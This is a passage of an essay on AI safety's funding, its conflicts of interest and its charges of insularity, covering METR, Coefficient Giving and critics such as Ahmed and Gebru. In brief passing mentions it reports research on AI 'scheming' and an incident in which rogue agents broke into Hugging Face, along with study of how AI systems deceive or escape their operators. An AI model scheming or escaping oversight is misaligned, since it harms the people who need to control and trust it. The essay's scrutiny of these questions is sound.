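Many evaluators might also want to work at the labs next. "Many researchers feel" that work on the most advanced models means working in industry, according to David Krueger in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, since universities can't afford to train such models and the companies keep their best ones closed. The labs also pay far more, and Barnes wrote that this hurts METR's recruiting because METR can raise only so much money. Refusing gifts from lab employees protects METR's independence but leaves it less money to keep people from joining the labs.

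Evaluators have written their own rules on conflicts of interest, and the rules are loose about jobs. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, has published a standard with a checklist question on whether anyone on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the company or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, can answer no. Bak-Coleman found that a member of the team for METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic had been in talks with Anthropic about a job, and that the checklist still recorded a "No". His evidence links to METR's own disclosures, so METR had not hidden the talks. But disclosure only lets readers give an assessment less weight, and most can't tell how much less. Keeping that person off the team would have been simpler, though METR would have lost some expertise.

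Social ties add to the dependence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it has worked from a shared research centre that also hosts lab staff. The test in METR's conflict-of-interest policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust an assessment materially less. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) suggests applying the test to another industry, by imagining that the companies were BP and Shell and that charities funded by oil investors paid for the inspectors. Most people would probably be suspicious. Their suspicion wouldn't show that any particular inspection was wrong, but an inspector is not much use if the public doesn't trust it.

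People move to the labs from the funders too. Joe Carlsmith describes his move to Anthropic in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He accepted shares in the company and planned to manage his finances so that he could afford to leave or see the shares lose value, but he acknowledged a continuing risk of distorted incentives. A commenter asked why he would take the shares at all, if his work might lead him to conclude that further training was unsafe. The question is fair, though his salary would have remained an incentive even if he had refused the shares.

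### What the essay predicts

The author of the Moloch essay offers some rough predictions. If the worry is justified, then within five years:

- Money from Anthropic shares will make up a dominant share of AI safety nonprofits' funding, which the author puts at more than 40%.
- Organisations whose published work recommends binding limits on frontier AI will grow more slowly than the field as a whole.
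- METR's budget will grow more slowly than those of evaluators more aligned with Anthropic, unless METR finds substantial money from governments or others outside the industry.

The author would concede the point if the field got more than half its funding from outside the industry and its findings led to binding limits on Anthropic.

These predictions are usefully specific and can be checked, but they would not settle much. The 40% figure measures financial dependence and doesn't show that the money changes anything. METR refuses donations from Anthropic's employees, so if those donations increase sharply across the field, METR could easily fall behind even if every donor wanted strict evaluators. Whether Anthropic faces binding limits depends on legislators at least as much as on watchdogs. The prediction about organisations that recommend limits is the best of them, because it concerns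 which conclusions get rewarded. But such groups might grow slowly for other reasons, such as legal restrictions on how private foundations can support lobbying.

The author also names some forces that could break the cycle. Governments are spending more on AI safety, and foundations outside effective altruism, such as Hewlett, MacArthur and Sloan, have begun to fund it. The movement's grantmakers may also have conflict-of-interest rules that the author doesn't know about. METR's list of donors suggests that an evaluator can find other funding. But more foundations would not give anyone a right to see an unreleased model, which only governments could create.

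### Would shareholders pay for lenient overseers?

The essay's author thinks the argument is weakest where it moves from many separate donations to capture. Anthropic has thousands of employees with differing views, and some may dislike the company's safety policy and fund people to attack it. The author concedes that employees of drug companies give to groups that criticise drug companies, but replies that the cycle only requires donors to lean generally in one direction, and expects colleagues who share friends, advisers and a stake in the company to do so.

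The simple version of the premise, that shareholders want weak oversight, is wrong about quite a few of them. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026) observes, without much sympathy, that many of the OpenAI and Anthropic employees who signed the July letter on preparing for a slowdown, which would bind their own employers, are about to become very rich. Jacob Coxon went further and resigned from Anthropic on 9 September because he feared that AI could cause human extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, 2026). Anthropic's shares began trading ten weeks later. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone has a strong reason to want strict overseers, whatever shares they own.

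A narrower version of the charge holds up better. A slowdown that applies to every lab would leave Anthropic in roughly the same position relative to its rivals, but a campaign to close Anthropic threatens the value of its employees' shares and their belief that they were right to work there. An employee could sincerely support the slowdown and never donate to the campaign. Resignations like Coxon's may strengthen this tendency, since the people who stay have fewer doubts on average.

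METR doesn't accept gifts from lab employees, so it doesn't have to guess which of these motives a donor has. The drawback is that it turns away employees who want a tougher inspector as well as those who hope for a gentler one.

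## The charge that the field thinks alike and shuts out other views

The charge that people in AI safety think alike doesn't depend on anyone's financial interest, so it would still apply if every AI safety organisation turned down money from the labs and their shareholders. The argument is roughly that most people in the field have read the same few books, taken advice from the same careers website and argued on the same forums, and so have the people who decide whether to fund them. On this view, when a hundred of them agree that AI might kill everyone, their agreement is much weaker evidence than a hundred separate judgements would be. If a premise they share is wrong, nobody inside the field is well placed to notice. The people who might notice, such as sociologists or engineers who find the idea of superintelligence confused, mostly work in what the field considers a different subject.

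### How the community passes on its beliefs

Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and politics, and four colleagues published the main scholarly version of the charge in 2024. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* is about how the AI safety community develops and sustains itself. Ahmed says in a podcast interview, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, that the team began in 2022, while she was at Princeton. They started with the grants of Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund and with 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers website. The paper examines four kinds of activity, which the team calls "sites": online community-building, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. It is an ethnography in the broad sense, a close description of a group's practices. Ahmed and her colleagues call it an "initial landscape", and it covers a whole field, whereas a traditional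 ethnographer might spend the same two years in one office.

The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, discovers the forums and decides to work on the risks of AI. The student takes a job at a company that builds language models and reads safety research on the same forums after work. The student then realizes that the community that influenced these decisions also shapes how governments think about AI.

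Career advice, online forums, forecasting and funding reinforce one another. Career advisers tell students which problems matter. 80,000 Hours rates causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness, and its job board has sent people to OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government. On the forums, people post research without peer review and others quickly build on it. Forecasters express shared hunches as numbers that politicians can repeat. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, recalls that Senator Chuck Schumer asked guests in turn at one of his AI forums for their "p(doom)", the probability of disaster. Prizes and grants bring in outsiders. Ahmed noticed that some computer science professors had used Future Fund money to get out of a term's teaching without looking into the fund's aims.

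Newcomers must earn "significant trust" from existing members to join the AI Alignment Forum, a selective offshoot of the forum LessWrong. Transformer reports that doing alignment research for a living is not enough. According to David Krueger, one reason safety researchers outside universities give for not publishing in the usual machine learning venues is that they already work with everyone they want to talk to.

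A study like Ahmed's can show that this route into the field exists, what people learn along it and what they must do to fit in. Writing these things down is useful because insiders tend to take them for granted. Such a study can't show how many people took the route, what they would have believed otherwise, or that their beliefs are false. The paper also can't show that AI safety is unusually closed, because by design it mostly leaves out parallel communities such as AI ethics.

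Every discipline has shared premises. Physics students, for example, read the same textbooks and learn from their elders which questions count as physics. This comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks that having a culture is a fault in itself. But an experiment can show that a view most physicists share is wrong, and nobody can run an experiment on whether superintelligence would wipe us out. The comparison leaves open whether AI safety has enough other ways of catching its mistakes.

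Ahmed's critics could also question how her paper was reviewed. It appeared in a special issue of the journal First Monday, and Jenna Burrell, one of the issue's editors, told Hendrix that the contributors peer-reviewed one another. Her co-editor, Jacob Metcalf, said they wanted a "supportive" process because earlier reviewers had objected to papers that openly criticized powerful people in computing. An alignment researcher could give much the same reason for posting on LessWrong, since most academics considered the subject fringe until recently. Both complaints about reviewers may well be fair, but both groups ended up with sympathetic reviewers.

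Ahmed also told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had seen forum users advise each other to play down a project's connection to effective altruism. If this is common, policymakers will overestimate how many independent voices they are hearing. But Ahmed gives no count, and some organisations, including METR, disclose their ties at length.

### Whether anyone catches the mistakes

Groupthink would show up as a failure to test alternatives. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers for signs of testing. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to refute its central claim. However, nine discussed their limitations in some depth, which would be unexpected if the researchers had stopped doubting their own work.

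The sample is only ten papers, and Navaie coded them all alone. Even so, the share of papers with outside verification is only about 28% at the upper end of the margin of error. The pilot has no comparison group of ordinary AI papers, but Navaie describes independent verification as limited in ordinary AI research too, so the weakness is probably not specific to safety research. It would still be serious there if, as safety researchers believe, their own mistakes could be catastrophic.

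Transformer quotes a group of researchers who compare the study of "scheming", in which an AI pursues hidden aims, with attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language. The ape researchers badly wanted to find language, and they read too much into what the apes did. Most papers that report scheming come from a small set of overlapping authors who already thought that very powerful AI might be near, so they could be making the same error. The worry was reasonable and is still a reason to read any one experiment with care, but researchers reading too much into transcripts can't account for the break-in at Hugging Face.

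It is easier to show that people in the field follow the same fashions than that they make the same mistakes. Transformer gives the example of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the individual parts of a model compute. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers around them. Some academics who study language processing add that newcomers to the subject keep reinventing existing methods.

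In *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of safety and ethics papers from 2020 to 2025, 34.9% of the 2,182 safety papers were about some form of interpretability. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training together made up 72%. Donors' preferences can't explain all of this, because many academics work on interpretability for their own reasons. The popularity of interpretability also hasn't stopped Google DeepMind from cutting back some of its mechanistic interpretability work.

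In the same study, 97.1% of safety papers appeared at mainstream machine learning and language-processing venues, which weakens the complaint that safety researchers avoid peer review. The figure excludes work posted only on forums, so it can't show how much of the field's thinking skips review.

### Gebru and Torres on a shared ideology

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who runs the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and Émile Torres, a philosopher who turned against the movement after ten years in it, trace the uniformity to an ideology. They group seven overlapping movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The movements differ, but a common theme is that technology could take humanity beyond its biological limits and into space. Their paper, which DAIR introduces in *The TESCREAL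 Bundle*, argues that these ideas have roots in eugenics and drive much of the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can.

Torres told Hendrix that profit explains why Google and Microsoft put billions into AI companies, but not why people founded DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. In Torres's account, the founders had absorbed the belief that a superintelligent machine would bring either utopia or extinction. Optimists and doomers disagree about the odds, but Torres thinks even the gloomiest doomers want AGI eventually and only believe we aren't ready. Their debate leaves out anyone who doesn't want the utopia, as well as narrower kinds of AI. Burrell, for instance, would return to ordinary engineering, where people build a system for one job, such as diagnosing a disease, and can test it for that job.

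This is partly convincing as history. Torres goes too far in claiming that without these movements we almost certainly wouldn't be talking about AGI, because the founders of AI research were already hoping for machines with human-level intelligence in the 1950s. Torres also concedes that many lab employees, including friends at DeepMind, reject the ideology or don't know how close they are to it. *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) is less careful. It calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and dwells on Bankman-Fried and on a mansion that effective altruists bought, which bear on the movement's judgement but not on whether AI is dangerous.

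The bigger problem is that we can't judge whether an idea is true by its origin. Someone who doesn't want to live forever or colonise space can still worry about an AI system that resists its operators.

The claim that the field crowds out attention to present harms doesn't depend on any of this history. Ahmed argues that when lawmakers listen to people with speculative fears, they lose time for problems that have testable solutions. Her example of a speculative fear is AI-assisted bioweapons, which might never have happened anyway. This is a weak objection to preparing for them, because people don't regret buying fire insurance when their house doesn't burn down. But she is right that legislators have limited time. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she adds that about a fifth of the people on TIME's recent lists of influential figures in AI come from AI safety, and that a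 newcomer could mistake their views for a consensus.

Research on present harms has not disappeared. *Whose Safety?* counted 4,226 ethics papers, almost twice the number of safety papers, although its sample included three specialist ethics venues that publish very little on safety. The gap in method is more worrying. Only about 1% of the safety papers studied people and 0.8% drew on systems in use, while 93.8% relied on automated metrics, compared with 68.5% of the ethics papers. Research done this way will tend to miss harms that depend on how a hospital or a police force uses a model. Catastrophic risks were also almost absent from the safety papers, which counts against the claim that an apocalyptic ideology dictates what safety researchers write.

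Defenders can reply that choosing what to study is not an error. A cancer institute that neglects heart disease can still be right about cancer. I think this reply succeeds against anyone who infers that the field's conclusions are false because its agenda is narrow.

The comparison with a cancer institute is a weaker answer to the complaint about attention, because AI safety specialists advise governments on AI in general, while a cancer institute doesn't usually advise the government on health in general.

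Some of the uniformity comes from how people define the field. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) observes that people often define it as exclusively or mainly about catastrophic harm. Under that definition, someone who thinks biased hiring software is the main danger works in AI ethics, so everyone left in AI safety agrees about catastrophe more or less automatically. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) rejects the division into two camps, and Ahmed says it never made sense to her either. However, co-authorship data suggest that researchers mostly write with their own side.

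### Whether funders discourage dissent

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both studied existential risk at British universities, criticised the field from within. In *Democratising Risk* (2021) they argued that it relied too heavily on one "techno-utopian" approach, which combined transhumanism, longtermism and a form of utilitarianism. They thought a small and unrepresentative group should not define risk for everyone else, and they wanted a wider range of methods and more democratic control. Cremer wrote on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, that senior scholars had privately warned them they could lose funding if they criticised the movement's central figures. She added that she and Kemp didn't know whether the fear was justified.

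People can stay silent for fear of losing a grant even if the funder would have taken criticism well. But the evidence here is a report of private conversations, and nobody can count the papers people decided not to write.

A reviewer writing on the EA Forum in 2025 used LinkedIn profiles and official biographies to check the backgrounds of AI safety grantmaking staff at Open Philanthropy, Longview, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and two smaller funders, Macroscopic Ventures and the Long-Term Future Fund. The reviewer had run an AI policy group that needed donors like these, and before that had refereed grant competitions for homelessness services. Only six of the staff had any experience of charities or philanthropy outside effective altruism. One had spent a decade as a chief development officer, probably raising money, three had a few years as team leads or front-line staff, and two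 had worked briefly in unrelated roles. As far as the reviewer could find, none of the staff had made grants at a traditional foundation.

Profiles leave things out, and the reviewer had a personal stake in how these funders judge applicants. But the funders saw a draft a week before publication, and the reviewer says their corrections didn't change the main point that the funders judge applications informally and subjectively.

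The backgrounds matter because AI safety funders get so little feedback. Malaria rates can show a funder which malaria grants worked, but someone who funds a paper on AI governance can't tell whether it made a catastrophe less likely, so nothing forces them to correct poor judgement. Written criteria would at least let others challenge that judgement. In the homelessness competitions, applicants knew they could earn up to eight points for providing the apartments they had promised. The reviewer found nothing similar for most AI governance grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders do estimate numerically how much good a dollar to each applicant would do, but those estimates needn't rest on any stated criteria.

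Earlier in the same series of posts, the reviewer had argued that the field funds too much research and too little political advocacy, partly because so many grantmakers have research backgrounds. Both sides of this dispute agree that AI might kill everyone. The reviewer's argument supports the charge that the funders think alike, but it is also the kind of open disagreement one would expect to see less of if the charge were true.

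Open Philanthropy has also paid people to disagree with it. As Schukraft (2023) reported, it held a contest for arguments that could change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how likely a catastrophe was. The contest received 135 submissions, and *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* puts the prize money at $225,000 for six winning entries. Open Philanthropy gave another $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for work that challenged its outlook. Under the name Coefficient Giving, it is also the main funder of Transformer, which published the article on the field's insularity.

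This is good evidence against the idea that critics get no hearing, but it barely addresses Cremer and Kemp's objection, which was about how people study risk and who gets a say. An entrant could win by arguing for a later date or a lower probability, but someone who thought a handful of experts shouldn't set priorities from such estimates had no obvious way to compete.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) has a similar limit. Its author interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and found them more divided than an outsider might expect, but acknowledged that the choice of experts was biased. The author asked them to answer from their own view of the world and not defer to others, which may have brought out disagreements that rarely surface at work. But the questions included what people had done to prevent the catastrophe and which research would most reduce existential risk.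 The experts could disagree about remedies when answering such questions, but had much less reason to discuss whether catastrophe is the right thing to study.

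## The reply that a small specialist field is bound to be close-knit

Defenders of AI safety can accept most of the facts behind these charges and still offer several replies, some much better than others. The small-field reply is that any specialist field this small and this young would look much the same. Defenders usually add that the donors stepped in when almost nobody else would, that the ties are public, that insiders disagree about a great deal, and that none of this bears on whether AI is dangerous.

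### How small the field is

80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* cites a 2025 count of 1,100 people working on existential risks from AI. The count covers a little over 100 organisations, with an average of about ten people each. It leaves out anyone whose employer doesn't describe its work as AI safety, and 80,000 Hours thinks the real number is a few thousand. By comparison, the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, employs 3,000 to 4,000. 80,000 Hours recruits people into the field, so it has a reason to stress how few there are. But even if its estimate were too low by half, AI safety would still be tiny next to environmental protection. Olson's (2026) *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* makes a rough estimate, based on the AI companies' staffing, that the people focused on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight.

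In a small field, ties follow from simple arithmetic. Suppose everyone in a field of 1,100 knows 100 of the others, chosen at random. Two people who have never met will then have about nine acquaintances in common (100 × 100 ÷ 1,100). With 3,000 people in the field they would have about three, and with 100,000 they would usually have none. So a journalist who picks two people in AI safety and looks for a mutual acquaintance will nearly always find one, even if everyone had met at random. The field's size also limits the supply of directors. A hundred organisations with five directors each need 500 directors, which is nearly half of the 1,100, so they must either share directors or recruit outsiders.

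Few people have the mix of technical and governance knowledge needed to judge whether a frontier lab is being careful, according to Kahn (2026) in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. Many of these experts own shares in the labs. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that excluding all shareholders could leave too few qualified auditors.

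Rajiv Dattani's career is a good example of this scarcity. Bak-Coleman points out that he sits on the board of METR, where he was once chief operating officer, and that he was a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which he co-wrote with 47 others, lists his affiliation as the AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer. That company has donated to AVERI, a think tank that promotes outside audits of AI labs and whose founder, Miles Brundage, is the paper's lead author. A critic could draw these ties as a web with Dattani in the middle, but they also look like the career of someone with a rare skill whom several organisations wanted.

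A tie with an innocent explanation can still cause harm. The only judge in a small town will probably know the defendant, and nobody would blame him for that, but people would still want a judge from the next town if the defendant were his brother. A small field may need stricter rules than a large one, because conflicts of interest come up more often and there are fewer people without ties to catch mistakes.

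The field's small size also makes some of the usual rules on independence hard to follow. In other industries, regulators often consider an auditor's independence threatened once a single client supplies 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor that worked only for five frontier labs, and was paid equally by each, would get 20% of its fees from every client. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that auditors could take on other kinds of client.

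The field could also be larger than it is. Brundage told Kahn that he would build "dream teams" from accounting firms, companies that test computer security, AI safety nonprofits and universities. An accountant on such a team needn't have met anyone at METR. The field's small size explains friendships and shared employers well, but it doesn't explain as well why organisations keep choosing insiders for jobs that outsiders could do.

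### Who would pay, and how soon

Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, told Smith that AI safety "seemed a lot weirder" ten years ago, and people asked why anyone would care about it. His organisation answered that even a low probability of something that might shape the whole future justified some attention. He says that Redwood Research and similar groups clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy. If only one or two donors will fund a subject, nearly every organisation working on it will share a funder, whatever the donors intend. eNCA reports that Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher, told AFP the movement's turn to AI had at first put him off, but he now thinks nobody would take the issue very seriously without its pioneers.

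That fairly explains how a few funders came to dominate the field, but it doesn't show that they should go on dominating it. The first funder of a field also has a lasting influence, because the people it backs become the senior figures who train and hire everyone else. And the excuse that nobody else would pay is getting weaker. Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS that new donors are joining Coefficient Giving "all the time", though the same staff still pick the grants when donors give through it. Berger expects most of the new AI wealth to go elsewhere. In a July 2026 debate recorded in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, he said "well under 50 percent" of donors' money was likely to come from people who defer to organisations like his.

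Berger also told Smith in September 2026 that building guardrails for AI was a natural job for philanthropy because government would not move as fast, and that "you don't necessarily want" companies regulating themselves. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, but he says these have struggled to keep staff. Donors can build expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and regulators can later hire the people donors have trained.

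The Hugging Face break-in is his best evidence. METR and Redwood published their investigation within six weeks of OpenAI's disclosure. They could work that quickly because donors had already spent years paying people to study how AI systems might deceive or escape their operators. Governments can be much slower. 80,000 Hours notes that about fifty years passed between the first scientific warnings about global warming and the Paris Agreement.

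Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford who debated Berger in July, accepts that philanthropy can do things that governments can't, but he objects to the idea that donors should therefore be left alone. He defines big philanthropy as "the direction of private assets toward public influence", which makes it an exercise of power, and he thinks power in a democracy deserves scrutiny more than gratitude. He described Bill Gates watching a documentary about a school curriculum while exercising, liking it and deciding to launch a pilot in American schools. Reich also has ideas about education when he exercises, but he doesn't have the money to carry them out. In his view, donors should pay for long experiments and then ask the public, usually through a legislature, to adopt the ones that work.

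Berger replied that large gifts differ from small ones only in degree, and that people may pursue their own idea of the good without justifying every dollar to the public. He added that markets and elections neglect some people. The main beneficiaries of a malaria vaccine, for instance, have little money and no vote in American elections.

I don't think the malaria example carries over well to AI. If AI might kill everyone, the potential victims include American voters. Future generations can't vote, as a longtermist could point out, but present voters already have an excellent reason to avoid extinction. The speed argument is a better defence of AI safety philanthropy, and it fits Reich's view better than either man's tone suggests. If donors are filling a gap until governments catch up, they should want governments to take over eventually, and we can check whether they help that happen.

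TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* raises a more practical problem. Much of the next wave of funding will come from shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. If those shares crashed, the budget for outside scrutiny would shrink, perhaps just as struggling labs began to cut corners. A crash might also slow AI development and leave less to scrutinise, but it would be odd to plan on that. A government inspectorate would at least not lose its funding for the same reason as the labs.

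### Ties in plain sight

Many of the network's ties are public, which counts against calling it a conspiracy. Bak-Coleman traced many of the evaluators' connections by reading their own websites and staff biographies. Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood is in public records. Asterisk ends its account of the July debate by disclosing that it receives money from Coefficient Giving. Reich mentioned during the debate that he had been on GiveWell's board when Open Philanthropy separated from it, so even this critic of big philanthropy has a tie to the network.

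This is a strong reply to anyone who alleges a secret plot, but it is weaker as a general defence, partly because the disclosure has gaps. Brundage and colleagues report that labs and outside evaluators usually work under confidential contracts, and that the public sometimes doesn't learn who the evaluators were. AVERI told Kahn the names of several funders, including Coefficient Giving, but described some of its other donors only as current and former non-executive employees of frontier labs. Brundage said that they "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. He may well be right, but outsiders can't check the motives of donors they can't identify. Bak-Coleman also objects that the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard lets evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

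The bigger weakness is that disclosing a conflict doesn't remove it. To mock the standard, Bak-Coleman invents a founder who gives his shares to his sister, leaves the company and sets up an evaluator with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. He could disclose all of this and still be the wrong person to write the report. He should recuse himself and let somebody else do the work.

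Recusal is difficult in a small field. If only twenty people can do a particular evaluation and six of them own shares in the lab, recusal excludes 30% of the experts, while disclosure excludes almost none. Brundage and colleagues show that the two can be combined. They would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, but let other team members hold shares if they disclose them. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between labs and auditors. If a long wait would exclude too many experts, someone who had just left a lab could do a narrow technical job under another person's direction. The authors acknowledge that a team could evade the rule by naming a lead auditor without conflicts and letting a conflicted expert do all the work, so they suggest making lead auditors sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

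### Disagreement inside the field

People who worry about AI disagree over whether to pause its development, what governments should require and whether it is ethical to work at a frontier lab. If they acted as a single network, they would probably not disagree so much in public. The effective altruism (EA) movement, which critics often treat as directing the network, is even more loosely organised. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, told AFP it was good that the movement had no leader or spokesperson, even if its story sometimes goes untold as a result. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism said that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis but that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety".

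Robinson is right, given how much more the movement spends on global health, and the point is a good answer to people who think the malaria nets are a front for something else. But it is much less relevant to AI safety, a field so small that a movement can spend most of its money on malaria and still be the field's main funder. Williams, who thinks effective altruists are too close to the AI industry to stop it, could accept everything Robinson said.

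Disagreement within a field can also hide the views that are missing from it. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and someone who puts it at 90% disagree widely, and both would probably feel that their field is diverse. But in a 2022 forecasting tournament that 80,000 Hours describes, AI experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3% on average, and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events, put it at 0.38%. People who share the superforecasters' view would be less likely to apply for jobs in AI safety, so the field can end up with few of them even if nobody excludes them. The disagreements within the field are therefore strong evidence against central direction but only weak evidence against the charge of uniformity.

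### Where a belief comes from

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. AI might be dangerous even if one billionaire paid every AI safety salary in the world for the worst of motives. People also worried about AI long before anyone funded work on its safety. Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would surpass humanity, and Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that we should expect them to take control at some stage. 80,000 Hours lists both predictions but sensibly adds that they are not strong evidence of danger, since brilliant people have often been wrong about the future.

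The concern now extends well beyond the field. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, an AI safety research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, more than twice the number of people counted in the whole field in 2025. The median respondent gave at least a 5% probability to human extinction or a comparable disaster from advanced AI. But researchers disagree, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called worries about extinction "preposterous". Neither Grace's place in the field nor LeCun's job at a company that made money from AI is evidence enough to refute them.

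Still, where a claim comes from matters a good deal when we can't check it ourselves. If a researcher publishes an experiment, other people can repeat it, so it makes no difference who paid for it. But a senator who asks a researcher how worried to be is relying on testimony, and its value depends on how the researcher came to believe it.

Suppose the senator initially puts the odds of a catastrophe at 1 to 100, and a real danger makes an expert twice as likely to give a warning. One warning doubles the odds to 2 to 100. Ten independent warnings would double them ten times, to about 10 to 1, so the senator should think a catastrophe about 90% likely. If all ten experts were only repeating one teacher, the odds should stay at 2 to 100. Real experts fall somewhere in between, because they read the same books but also check some things themselves.

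Critics often miss a limit to the discount. Learning that ten witnesses share a source should move the senator back towards what she thought before she heard them, but it gives her no reason to think the danger is less likely than she did then. Critics who show that the field's agreement is worth little have weakened one argument for worrying about AI, but they still have to address the experiments and incidents that anyone can examine.

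### Where the positions part

Neither critics nor defenders seriously deny that the ties exist, and few of them would say that a tie proves misconduct. They disagree on four points, all of which are at least partly questions of fact.

1. **How concentrated are money and control?** A network can only be steered if a few people hold the wheel. Critics see a handful of donors, and defenders see a growing number of them who don't take orders from one another. It matters who chooses the grants as well as whose money it is.
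2. **Do the ties exceed what the field's size predicts?** The small-field reply implies that AI safety should look about as close-knit as other specialist fields of similar size and age. If it is much more so, smallness can't be the whole explanation.
3. **Do the ties change what people do?** This matters most for the dependence charge. An evaluator might have friends at every lab and still publish findings that embarrass them, while another with a single tie goes easy on the company that might hire its staff.
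4. **Does the network make beliefs or gather believers?** People may become alarmed about AI because of the courses, forums and grants, or they may seek these out because they are already alarmed. Sacks needs the network to have created much of the alarm. The uniformity charge can survive either way, since a field that only gathers believers will still be short of people to tell it that it is wrong.

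## How concentrated the money is

Coefficient Giving directs roughly 70% of the philanthropic money for AI safety. The best basis for that estimate is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for grant seekers, which lists what eleven funders gave in 2025. Coefficient gave about $400 million of the $554 million total, or 72%. Longview Philanthropy came next with $60 million, followed by the Survival and Flourishing Fund with $35 million and Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, with $30 million. No other funder on the list gave more than $10 million.

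Many of these figures are guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another. Longview's total probably overstates its AI spending, since Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* describes spending on nuclear risk as well as AI in the same year. The list also leaves out most individual donors. But the digest would have to be missing about $250 million for Coefficient's share to fall to half.

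Coefficient Giving directed 72% of the money, but the donors behind the grants are slightly less concentrated. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed more than $1 billion across all causes, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. If its AI grants had the same mix, Moskovitz and Tuna supplied about $320 million of the $554 million, or 58%.

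### Why the published totals disagree

Coefficient's spending on AI safety in 2025 was $157 million, $351 million or $400 million, depending on what is counted. The smallest figure, from the CEO's letter, covers only technical research and is up from $46 million in 2024. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $351 million for technical research, security and building the field, up from $168 million in 2024. The digest's $400 million is the sum of public grants from two Coefficient funds, one of which covers catastrophic risks in general. The digest has no figure for grants that Coefficient never published. Using $351 million instead of $400 million lowers Coefficient's share to 70%.

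Totals also go out of date quickly. In March 2026 Alexander Berger warned that Coefficient's AI giving might not grow dramatically that year. By September Coefficient was on track to commit over $1 billion to AI. It had committed $352 million in August alone, about as much as in all of 2025. Its largest ever AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

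These amounts are commitments, and a three-year grant can count in full in its first year. Berger told Smith that Coefficient would give away about $2 billion in 2026 across all causes, and TNW reports that roughly half of that is for GiveWell's recommended health charities. That leaves about $1 billion for AI, biosecurity, farm animals and other causes, so Coefficient will presumably pay some of the AI money in later years.

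The $336 million figure that critics often repeat is out of date. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, commits more than that in some months. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* reached the figure by adding up the AI safety grants in Open Philanthropy's database from 2017 to 2024. This is an outsider's count, and it defines AI safety fairly narrowly. It includes research on reducing risks from advanced AI, such as extinction, but leaves out work on fairness, privacy, disinformation and jobs.

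*Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes the same $336 million in two incompatible ways. It first calls the sum AI safety funding since 2017, which matches the overview, but later calls it everything Coefficient has distributed "across all causes since 2011". According to KQED, Coefficient has directed over $8 billion since 2014, so the second description is wrong by a factor of more than twenty.

Another common claim is that about $490 million of the $840 million Coefficient granted in 2025 went to long-term risk. Coefficient directed over $1 billion that year, so the $840 million can't be its total. It may be Good Ventures' share, since subtracting other donors' $200 million leaves a little over $800 million. The $490 million is plausible if "long-term risk" covers more than AI. Coefficient's $351 million for AI and $65 million for biosecurity make $416 million, and policy work or grants to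 effective altruist groups could account for the rest. But $490 million is too high for AI safety alone, because AI received only about a third of Coefficient's money in 2025, by its own numbers.

### An index of concentration

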